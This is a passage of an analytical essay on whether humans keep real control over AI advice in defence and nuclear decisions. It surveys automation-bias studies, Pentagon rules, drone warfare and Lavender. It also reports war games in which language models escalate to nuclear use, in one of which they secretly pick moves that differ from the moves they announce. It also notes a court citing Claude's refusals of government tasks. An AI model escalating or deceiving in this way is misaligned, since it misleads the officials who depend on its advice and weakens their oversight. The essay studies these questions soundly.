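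*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy. It compared them with 702 members of the earlier sample who were similar in age and education. The cadets trusted the algorithm more appropriately and were less prone to automation bias. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and lessons on AI may explain this, but they cannot prove it. The academy also selects its cadets, so they may have been more careful before they arrived. Even so, the study is evidence against the view that automation bias is a fixed human trait that training cannot change.

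Aversion to machine advice can be just as deadly. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with their own mistaken identification.

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey showed in 2015 that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster, even when they had also seen the algorithm do better overall. The same researchers later found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, and that permission to make tiny adjustments increased their willingness almost as much as permission to make large ones. This gives some experimental support to the suspicion that formal sign-off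 makes it easier for officials to let a machine decide in practice, since even a veto they hardly ever use could make them more comfortable relying on it.

People still distinguish between consulting an AI and letting it act for them. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, showed 121 adults three AI advisers that answered everyday moral dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. Participants then chose which adviser, if any, to use for new tasks. They rejected all three in 12 per cent of choices about which to consult and 38 per cent of choices about which to let act for them. When they only wanted advice, they most often picked the adviser that shared their values but recommended the opposite of what those values seemed to favour. This is encouraging, because someone who seeks out a challenge is still thinking about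 the decision. But these were hypothetical personal choices, made without the pressure of a large caseload.

### When a veto improves the result

Suppose an AI system recommends one of two options in each of 1,000 cases and is right in 900. An official overrides it 100 times. Thirty of her overrides fix errors and 70 reverse correct advice, so the number of right decisions falls from 900 to 860. She exercised real judgment, but the public would have done better if she had accepted every recommendation.

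Each good override adds one right decision and each bad one removes one, so her veto improves the result only when more than half of her overrides are right. If the system improves to being right in 990 of the 1,000 cases, even a perfect reviewer can add only 10 right decisions, and a fallible one helps only if she rejects very few correct recommendations. The table shows how many correct recommendations she could reject before her mistakes cancelled out her gains, assuming she catches 60 per cent of the system's errors.

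| Correct recommendations in 1,000 | Most that a veto can add | Errors she catches | Share of correct advice she can wrongly reject before the veto does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 100 | 60 | 6.7 per cent |
| 990 | 10 | 6 | 0.6 per cent |
| 999 | 1 | 0.6 on average | 0.06 per cent |

This treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they rarely are. If an error that she catches would have cost *k* times as much as one that she introduces, the veto breaks even when 1 in *k* + 1 of her overrides is right. With *k* at 9, she can be wrong nine times out of ten. Holding fire for a few minutes may cost little, while firing at an airliner costs hundreds of lives. So a human veto over irreversible acts can be worth keeping even if the human is usually mistaken, as long as it only lets her stop the act and not start one. (Against an incoming missile, of course, holding fire may be the irreversible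 mistake.)

American judges who set bail have faced something close to this test, because they often see an algorithm's recommendation and may override it. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang estimated in 2023 that 90 per cent of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm, and seem to have done so by using relevant information it lacked and reacting less to striking events. A constitution gives the veto to whoever holds the office, even though figures like these would lead a firm to give it only to the people who use it well.

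In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, doctors similarly gained little from access to a language model that outperformed them. Fifty American physicians worked through written cases, and the median score was 76 per cent for those who could consult GPT-4 and 74 per cent for those who could not. GPT-4 by itself scored 16 percentage points above the unaided doctors.

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments in 2024 and found that people working with AI did better than people alone. But on average the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Adding AI helped when people were better alone, but adding people hurt when AI was better alone. The losses came mainly in decision tasks, while people and AI did relatively well together at creating content. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI has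 since improved and now outperforms people on more tasks. If the pattern still holds, human review should therefore reduce accuracy on more tasks than it did then.

Chess, Altman's example, shows what people contributed when they still worked in partnership with computers. In June 1998 Garry Kasparov and Veselin Topalov drew a match 3–3 in which each could consult a computer. A month earlier, without computers, Kasparov had won 4–0. The computers helped the players avoid the mistakes that usually separated them. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any mix of people and machines, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. The amateurs were good at working out which program to believe in which position, a skill that a minister with several AI advisers might also need. That skill stopped helping once the programs had few weaknesses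 that a person could spot. But the goal in chess is fixed in advance, so chess is a much better comparison for missile interception than for setting a budget.

### What months of good advice do to a reviewer

Most of these experiments are short. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes and Park and colleagues' study took 21, so neither could show how people change as they get used to a machine that is nearly always right.

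Older work on automation suggests that people check a system less when it is consistently reliable. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers run a flight simulation in which an automatic monitor sometimes missed an engine fault. Volunteers caught 82 per cent of the missed faults when the monitor's reliability kept changing, but 33 per cent when it stayed constant. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which concluded that people make significantly more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies. Superior AI advice would presumably be consistently accurate, and therefore among the hardest kinds to supervise.

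People who rely on AI may lose skill as well as attention. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found a precancerous growth 28.4 per cent of the time before the centres adopted it and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so other changes could explain part of the fall. Still, the periods were only a few months apart, a short time compared with a parliamentary term. A ministry could check its officials for a similar decline by having them work without AI for one week a year.

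### Simulated crises

War games put players in a fictional crisis and record their choices. An article in War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, argues that games are valuable for showing how and why players decide, as well as what they decide, particularly when organisers run a game only once or twice. Organisers can run games with AI players hundreds of times, but they then discuss the decisions afterwards with an AI rather than a person.

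*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, published by the American research organisation RAND in 2020, describes an early war game on machine speed. Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues set it in a future East Asia where the United States, China and their neighbours had many autonomous weapons. The speed of these systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. The game also suggested that how each side divided decisions between people and machines could change the course of a crisis. If one side's weapons respond within seconds while the other's wait for an officer's decision, the officer may still have the final say but find that the situation has changed before she can use it. The game illustrates this problem, but one game cannot show how likely it is.

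In a later game, in 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put language models in charge of eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five models showed significant escalation at first. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear ones. Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer models in 2025. Because these experiments had no human in the loop, they measure the advice a human reviewer would receive, but not whether she would reject it.

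*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with human experts in a war game. The 214 experts, who had backgrounds in the military, government, intelligence or academia, played in 48 teams and faced a crisis between American warships and Chinese militia vessels near Taiwan. Three OpenAI models then simulated teams playing the same game. Of 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the more capable models were less like the experts. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, but they also had a stronger tendency to hold fire unless fired upon. The discussions they wrote for their simulated teams had what Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony", and describing a player as a pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference. A leader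 who asks one model to argue several sides of a question may therefore get much less disagreement than from a few real advisers.

Lamparth and colleagues also told some of the human teams that a new AI weapon was highly accurate and others that it was not, and varied how well its crew had trained. Neither difference significantly affected the rules the experts set for using the weapon, so people can keep the final say over a machine and still take no account of how good it is.

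Another early game had the opposite result on escalation. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes a Taiwan exercise held in December 2023, in which the human team was proactive and at times aggressive, while the AI's recommendations were consistently more reactive and defensive. Following the AI's advice would apparently have calmed the crisis. All of these models are now old, and the conflicting results are a reason not to call AI in general hawkish or cautious.

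In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three more recent models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent backed down only a quarter of the time.

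All-out nuclear war was rarer, occurring three times. Only Gemini chose it deliberately. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation, and a random accident built into the game raised it to the maximum. Payne included such accidents to represent miscommunication or technical failure, and only the side that suffered one knew it was an accident. In those two games, a human who approved GPT-5.2's order would have approved less escalation than occurred.

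GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. In games without one, it was so restrained that it lost every time, and its median peak on Payne's scale was 175, roughly nuclear posturing. With a deadline, its median peak was 900, beyond a threat of strategic nuclear attack, and it won three-quarters of the games. Claude peaked at about 850 with or without a deadline, so the effect does not hold for every model, and Payne notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios whose other details may have mattered. If some models do behave this way, their advice would become most aggressive when time was short, which is also when a leader would depend on it most, and tests in calm conditions would not have revealed the problem.

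Payne's games also give a rough idea of how long a person would need to read the AI's advice. The models wrote about 780,000 words over 329 turns with two players each, or nearly 1,200 words per decision. A leader could read that in five minutes, which is fast enough for a crisis that lasts days but too slow for the exchange of machine-speed attacks that RAND imagined. Checking the reasoning would take much longer, since an aide would have to confirm each claim about the enemy from another source.

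In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models single questions instead of running games. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation, and the models chose from fixed lists of options with no answer marked as correct. Varying the countries and wording produced about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model, and nearly all of these were threats. Gemini chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, yet it was also the model most likely to choose no escalation.

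These rates are far below what one might expect from Payne's games. The two studies used mostly different models, and a model answering a single question faces no opponent who can provoke, deceive or corner it. Neither number is a reliable estimate of how often an AI adviser would recommend nuclear use in a real crisis.

The result on consistency is more useful for human review. Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times, changing only the order of the options, and all five answers agreed on just 43 per cent of the escalation questions. A president who asks once gets a confident recommendation and no sign that the same model might have given a different one if the options had been reordered. Her staff could easily check by reordering them and asking again. If the answers differ, somebody has to choose between them, so unstable advice leaves a human with a real decision,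 provided she knows about the disagreement.

People also influence the AI's advice through how they word the question. Three of the eight models chose nuclear options more often when they were also told that the state's survival was at stake and that a nuclear strike was possible. Seven of the eight chose them most often when advising North Korea. An aide who types the question may therefore shape the recommendation more than the president who approves it.

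Nobody has a good explanation for the escalation. League and Dawson (2026), who ran a game between two AI-played nuclear powers with a border dispute, say in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that its source is unknown. Possible causes include the military writing in a model's training data, the way a game rewards winning, and the wording of the instructions. The cause matters for reviewers because instructions can be rewritten quickly, while a habit that comes from training may reappear in every system a government can buy.

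### How ministers differ from players

A minister who trusts a bad recommendation could lose her job, a risk that experiments on cadets cannot reproduce. That risk might make her check the advice more carefully, or it might make her follow the AI because she could then blame it. Players in war games also don't have voters, rivals in their own party or a secret service with its own view of the facts.

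A minister also has better ways to resist AI advice than most experiments allow. Participants usually work alone and either accept an answer or reject it. A minister can ask for a third option, send the file back, consult a rival system or wait a week, and much of her influence over the decision may come from doing so. A study that counts only overrides would miss this. But an experimenter knows the right answers and can tell participants how they did. A minister may wait years to learn whether she was right to reject a recommendation, and often never finds out, so she has little chance to get better at judging when to reject one.

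Two exercises have used more experienced players. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games that a Washington research centre ran in early 2023. The players had worked in national security for at least ten years and received different amounts of information about a rival's use of AI. In 2026, according to the National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), NATO defence attachés played an Arctic crisis against an AI-run Russia, and Russia specialists then judged how plausibly it had behaved. These players are closer to real government decision-makers than surveyed students are, but both exercises studied AI mainly as something the enemy has. According to European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent*, direct evidence about AI advisers in nuclear crises is scarce because the real systems are classified and many do not exist yet. It recommends war games with proper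 experimental controls.

A government could test whether its own serving ministers still decide by giving them an AI system that is usually right, planting a few serious errors in its advice, and repeating the test after six months of daily use. But a minister who approved a planted error would have a strong reason to keep the result secret.

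## Weapons and nuclear launch: what armed forces have done

Armed forces already act on AI advice in real operations, against enemies who also use AI, and a slow decision can lose them a battle. In conventional war, the norm that humans make the final decision has loosened, first on the battlefield and more recently in American plans. The United States, Britain, France and China have all affirmed that a human must stay in control of nuclear launch.

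### What the American rule requires

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, a directive it issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. Under the definition that the Federation of American Scientists quoted in 2012, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. The directive requires designers to leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

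The Pentagon's directive does not ban weapons that choose their own targets, though people often think it does. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office that revised the directive, told reporters in 2023 that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. Most such weapons must pass a review by senior officials before development and again before use. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent, and Congress has since legislated on notification of these waivers, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. Defences that shoot down missiles aimed at a ship or base need no such review if an operator supervises them. The Pentagon therefore relaxed human approval first for interception, where people agree on what counts as success and have only seconds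 to act.

"Appropriate" has no agreed meaning. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats said in 2016 that the term was deliberately vague because the right amount of human judgment depends on the weapon and the setting. The directive does not require constant control, so a commander may satisfy it by deciding when and where to switch a weapon on.

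The line between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons is also hard to apply. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. A Just Security article describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks, which aircraft spotted 20 minutes before launch. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the swarm hunts for them one by one, it's unclear whether the commander or the software chose those targets.

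A larger gap in the directive concerns advice, because it excludes systems that are not weapons, and these arguably include programs that only recommend targets. If such a program picks a building and an officer sends an ordinary guided bomb, a human has officially selected the target, even if she knew nothing about it beyond the recommendation. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes closing this gap by treating the software that finds and selects targets as a weapon system. This seems right for anyone who cares whether a human actually makes the decision, because most of it is made before anyone releases a bomb.

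### From approving to monitoring

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on *joint targeting*, the procedure American forces use to decide what to fire at. It did not publish the document, but Bloomberg reviewed it, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report. The doctrine describes current practice as a human in the loop who initiates actions. A new chapter on the future describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the human on the loop. The chapter also contains the argument from competitive pressure almost word for word: the speed of war and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

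The same doctrine warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, calls for clear ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them, and keeps commanders responsible for what their forces strike. Asked about it, a Pentagon official said that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. These positions are compatible because the official described present practice and the chapter describes a possible future. But the promise of a human in the loop covers only "critical" decisions, and the Pentagon decides which those are.

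President Trump then ordered a revision of the weapons directive itself. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which he signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and told it to review the directive every year. The memorandum requires AI systems to respect the chain of command, which it defines as a succession of individuals, so formal authority stays with people. But it never mentions human judgment over the use of force, and it mentions human oversight only once, in a complaint that competitors use military AI with little regard for such oversight. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, a standard that a system with a human on the loop can meet.

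Critics objected within days. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rushed rewrite that shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment. EPIC accused the administration of paying lip service to constitutional rights in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

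The 90 days ended on 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an updated directive by early December 2026, so the 2023 text is the latest public version, and outsiders cannot tell whether the directive still calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment". A revision could exist unpublished, as the targeting doctrine did for two months, and Trump's memorandum also calls for a classified annex.

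Congress has tried to put part of the directive into law, where a defence secretary couldn't remove it. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a Senate committee approved such rules in the summer of 2026 as part of the annual defence bill for fiscal year 2027. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the bill would make some of the directive's testing rules permanent and require the Pentagon to tell Congress about incidents with autonomous weapons. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who wrote some of the provisions, said that "Lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm". But the bill requires human judgment without describing it, so it would also preserve the directive's vagueness. The rules won't bind anyone until both houses pass the same text and the president signs it.

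Rules of this kind need people to apply them. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarises an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on four projects said that their requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use. Without that monitoring, having a human on the loop is of little use. The office that teaches these principles had filled three of its 10 posts. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage.

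The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports that on 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, saying that war was changing faster than the process to support it. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports deadlines of 7 January 2027 for naming a nominee for commander and 1 October 2027 for a first operating capability. The new command needs legislation, though the memo's signatories suggest that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress is slow. Its approved mission is to build cheap unmanned forces quickly and win on cost, and does not mention who decides to fire. If Legro is right that a service's settled beliefs about how to win predict its conduct better than international rules do, the new command matters more than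 the wording of the directive, because its officers' careers will depend on autonomous weapons.

### Anthropic against the Pentagon

One public fight over human control began with a supplier, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. According to *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic was the first frontier AI developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. Its contract terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose and set a deadline in late February 2026, but Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused.

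He said that today's models are too unpredictable to take humans out of the loop completely, but that Anthropic was "not categorically against fully autonomous weapons", as Fortune (2026) reported. He also said that a private company could not keep settling such questions and that Congress should set the limits. Because his objection to autonomous weapons is about reliability, it protects the norm only until models become reliable enough.

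The Pentagon objected that by training its model to refuse certain tasks, a supplier makes a military decision in advance, from outside the chain of command. On 3 March Hegseth barred Anthropic from defence contracts as a supply chain risk, under two laws. Anthropic sued, claiming he had punished it for its views on AI safety, and said the ban had cost it billions of dollars.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation under one of the laws and found unlawful retaliation. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority cited evidence that Claude had refused tasks from government users, and found it reasonable to fear that a defence system running on it might "fail to engage". Judge Karen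 Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law to address threats such as foreign sabotage, not American companies that openly build safety limits into their products.

Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains how both rulings can stand. The appeals court accepted that one law requires a hostile motive and that Anthropic had none, but held that the other law requires only a reasonable fear of failure. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The court had not decided two days later, and in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely.

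Both sides can claim to defend human decision-making. Anthropic wanted a person to approve each use of force, and the Pentagon wanted elected and appointed officials, not a company, to choose how much human approval to require. The Pentagon's argument is strong as a matter of democratic authority, but it leaves open how officials would use that freedom, and its practical effect is to remove one of the few outside checks on a move to full autonomy. NSPM-11 extends that effect to other suppliers. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or restrict an AI system the armed forces depend on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies.

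### What happens under fire

Drones account for an estimated 70 per cent of Russian casualties in Ukraine. Pilots fly most of the small attack drones by video link, and jammers or hills often cut the link in the last few hundred metres. Both armies have therefore added software that can finish the attack. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and the drone follows and hits it even after the link is lost.

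Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, reported in 2025 that software that keeps guiding a drone without a human raised the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army needs nearly seven drones for each hit without the software and fewer than two with it. These are rough estimates, but few other cases show so large a measured gain from letting a machine continue without a human. An army that refused the software would need several times as many drones and pilots near the front for the same number of hits.

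Humans give up little of the decision at this stage. The pilot chose the target, and although she can't call the drone back after losing the link, a gunner can't call back a shell either. Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, which struck airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025, worked in much the same way. According to Just Security, operators selected the final target groups, while the drones could steer, prioritise among targets and detonate without a signal.

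The evidence is weaker for the next step, letting the drone find its own target. Ukrainian intelligence says that Russia's V2U drone, in use since February 2025, can choose and attack targets with no operator, but this is Ukraine's account of an enemy weapon. A United Nations report in 2021 described Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya hunting retreating fighters without a data link. Some analysts concluded that the drones were fully autonomous, which the manufacturer disputes. Israel's Harpy, by contrast, has been able to find and destroy enemy radars by itself since the early 1990s. It caused less alarm, presumably because radars emit a signal that few civilian objects share.

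Some armed forces use less autonomy than their weapons allow. The American company Anduril sells a drone, the Altius, that can carry out a whole mission while an operator watches. The company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each attack. This is evidence that a norm can restrain people who have the technology to ignore it. But the restraint depends partly on settings and procedures, which an army under pressure could change within hours, long before any treaty or directive addressed the change.

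Advice about targets raises a different problem, because the human has the formal power to refuse it but may lack the time to do so. Aviv Kochavi, who headed Israel's armed forces during the fighting of 2021, said in 2023 that the military used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that an AI system had produced 100 a day in that fighting.

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 published interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that rated how likely Gaza's residents were to be militants. The officers said that it had flagged as many as 37,000 people early in the war. One said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mostly to check that the target was a man. The magazine also reported that the army knew from a sample that about 10 per cent of the names were wrong. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify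 militants. It called the system a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently.

If the officers' figures are right, one person spending 20 seconds on each of the 37,000 names could have approved the entire list in about 206 hours, and some 3,700 of the names would have been mistakes. Spending half an hour on each would have taken 18,500 hours, or about nine working years. No army staffs target review on that scale, so a machine that multiplies the number of targets will make approval a formality unless commanders also cap how many they strike. Not everyone on such a list becomes a target, and human analysts also make lists with errors. Even so, 20 seconds is much less than the two minutes the minister with 200 approvals a day could give each licence.

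American forces used AI in the 2026 war with Iran, and Anthropic's tools were among those on the classified networks that supported operations. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded American forces in the region, said in March that AI had cut some tasks from hours or days to seconds and that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. The speed he described makes his claim about human decisions harder to assess. If a target file takes seconds to assemble, it matters how long an officer then spends on it, and the Pentagon has not said how long that is.

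In the deadliest reported error of that war, a strike hit an elementary school beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base in the city of Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. The Pentagon announced an investigation, and Bloomberg's report contains no evidence that AI chose the school. According to the report, some targeting experts hope that more automation would prevent mistakes, for example by comparing a target with public maps and flagging anything odd for a human. Such a check would improve the decision but still leave it to an officer.

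### Promises about nuclear launch

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France told a conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would keep humans involved in and in control of every action critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear weapons. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

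The first promise covers more than the second because "informing" includes the work of the satellites, radars and analysts used to warn a president that an attack has begun. Under the Lima wording, a government could automate all of that, provided that a person gave the order. There is no way to verify either promise, and one is hard to imagine, since no nuclear state would let inspectors watch its launch drill.

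The US defence act for fiscal year 2025 makes it national policy that AI should not weaken nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's launch decision, but it attaches no penalty. A 2023 bill to prohibit autonomous launch did not become law. In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced S.4113, which would prohibit the Pentagon from using AI to launch a nuclear weapon and also limit autonomous killing and domestic surveillance. The bill is separate from the fiscal year 2027 defence bill and has no legal effect unless enacted. The American rule on nuclear launch is therefore mostly custom and declared policy, much like the rule on conventional weapons, and a president could change the declarations without Congress.

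Nuclear launch is different because no major officeholder is asking to let AI make the decision. General Anthony Cotton, then head of American nuclear forces, said in 2024 that he wanted AI to help commanders take in information faster but that it must never make the decision.

### The minutes before a launch

A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast may take less than half that. In that time, satellites detect the launch, officers judge whether it is real, and aides reach the president and explain the options. The president then has between six and ten minutes to choose, according to common estimates. Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs that he would have had six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar screen.

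The deadline comes from policy as well as physics. The president needs to hurry to fire land-based missiles before the incoming ones destroy them. American submarines at sea would survive, so she could wait, absorb the attack and still retaliate. Planners have kept the faster option for decades because it makes an enemy less confident of a successful first strike. It also means that the president, despite her full authority, contributes very little to the decision, since she chooses from a short list of options that others wrote, using information she can't check.

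Much can depend on the people who supply warnings of an attack. On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet command centre south of Moscow when a new satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. His job was to pass on warnings, but he reported a false alarm because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radars showed nothing. The satellites had misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket engines.

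Petrov had no power to launch anything, so a rule requiring a human to make the final decision would not have protected his role. Yet he exercised more judgment than most leaders could have in the minutes left to them. AI in early warning would replace or assist people in his position. A human could then still formally decide whether to launch, but without the benefit of doubts like Petrov's about the warning.

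A better warning system could even make a false alarm more dangerous. Let *a* be the chance of a real attack on a given day and *f* the chance of a false alarm on a day without one. If the system never misses an attack, the chance that an alarm is real is

a / (a + f(1 − a))

Suppose that *a* is one in a million on an ordinary day and one in a thousand in a severe crisis. These numbers are invented to illustrate how belief should change.

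| Chance of a false alarm per day | Alarm on an ordinary day is real | Alarm in a severe crisis is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 per cent | 91 per cent |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 50 per cent | 99.9 per cent |

Officers using the cruder system see a false alarm about every 27 years and have good reason to doubt any alarm that comes without warning. The better system makes false alarms a hundred times rarer, which is a large gain in safety, but a president has much less reason to question one when it comes, and almost none in a crisis.

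The figure of one in a million would also be impossible to check, because it corresponds to one false alarm in about 2,700 years and no system has run that long. Nobody has recordings of a real nuclear attack, so engineers would have to train and test the AI on simulations and peaceful launches. A system might do very well in these tests and still fail on something like sunlight on clouds. In 1979 American warning computers displayed a large Soviet attack because someone had loaded a training exercise, and officers needed several minutes to rule it out by checking the sensors directly.

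Petrov could compare the satellite data with the radar data because he received them separately. An AI that merges every source into a single estimate, say a 98 per cent chance of attack, saves time but hides any disagreement between the sources. It would be safer to let AI process each source and leave the comparison to people. The 2022 promise covers "informing", so it can support this, but only if governments read the word to mean that a person evaluates the warning rather than just forwarding it.

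### The Soviet machine that waited

The Soviet Union came closer than any other state to automating retaliation. Its leaders feared that an American strike would kill them before they could give an order, so engineers built Perimeter, which became operational in 1985. According to David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), the leadership could switch the system on in a crisis. Perimeter then checked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and for contact with the military command. If it detected explosions and could not reach the command, it passed the authority to launch to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could fire command rockets, which would fly over the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles.

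Soviet planners considered a version of the system with no humans in the final step but rejected it, even though theirs was the most frightened government in this history. It is less certain how much the officers in that step could have decided for themselves. They would have been in a bunker, relying only on what the system showed them, after it had indicated that their leaders were dead.

Perimeter may also have given Soviet leaders more time to decide whether to launch. A leader who knows that retaliation will follow his death has less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. Automating one step can therefore protect human judgment at another, so counting the automated steps doesn't show whether people have lost control. But an error in the automatic part could start a war when no one who might correct it could be reached. A Russian commander said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service.

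Two American analysts, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued in War on the Rocks in 2019 that the United States needs something similar because faster and stealthier missiles leave a president less time to respond. Most specialists who replied disagreed, and no administration has adopted the idea. But armed forces have already accepted the same argument for interception and for jammed drones, and it gets stronger as warning times shrink.

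### China, Russia and a dialogue without agreed terms

China has long said that it would never use nuclear weapons first, which removes some of the pressure for instant decisions. It accepted the Lima statement but has not joined the broader commitment of 2022. Its position on conventional weapons forbids little, though it sounds strict. In a 2022 paper to UN talks, China defined an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon as one that is lethal, operates without human control from start to finish, cannot be stopped, kills indiscriminately, and learns to exceed what people expect of it. Almost no army would want a weapon with all five features, and a drone that picks its own targets but has an off switch falls outside the definition.

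Russia has joined neither nuclear statement. In December 2024, Russia, Belarus and North Korea cast the only votes against a UN resolution on autonomous weapons, which 166 countries supported. Russian diplomats argue that existing law is enough. Russia is also developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that would travel thousands of miles. A human would order its launch, but it might then have to steer itself for days, and it is unclear whether anyone could recall it.

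On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular exchange that it called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. China's statement the next day called the exchange the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The announcement contained no new verifiable commitment on weapons. The incident channel may be more useful than the talks, because a state whose autonomous weapon had fired by mistake could say so before the other side responded. However, armed forces rarely admit mistakes within minutes, as this would require.

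The United States and China agreed in 2024 to keep humans in control of nuclear launch, but they have no comparable agreement on conventional weapons. NSPM-11 accuses competitors of neglecting human oversight, and the April doctrine treats their progress as a reason to loosen American practice. The Chinese government can read the full memorandum and press reports about the doctrine. Mutual restraint between the two countries could depend on trust, which these documents reduce.

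### Why launch has stayed with people

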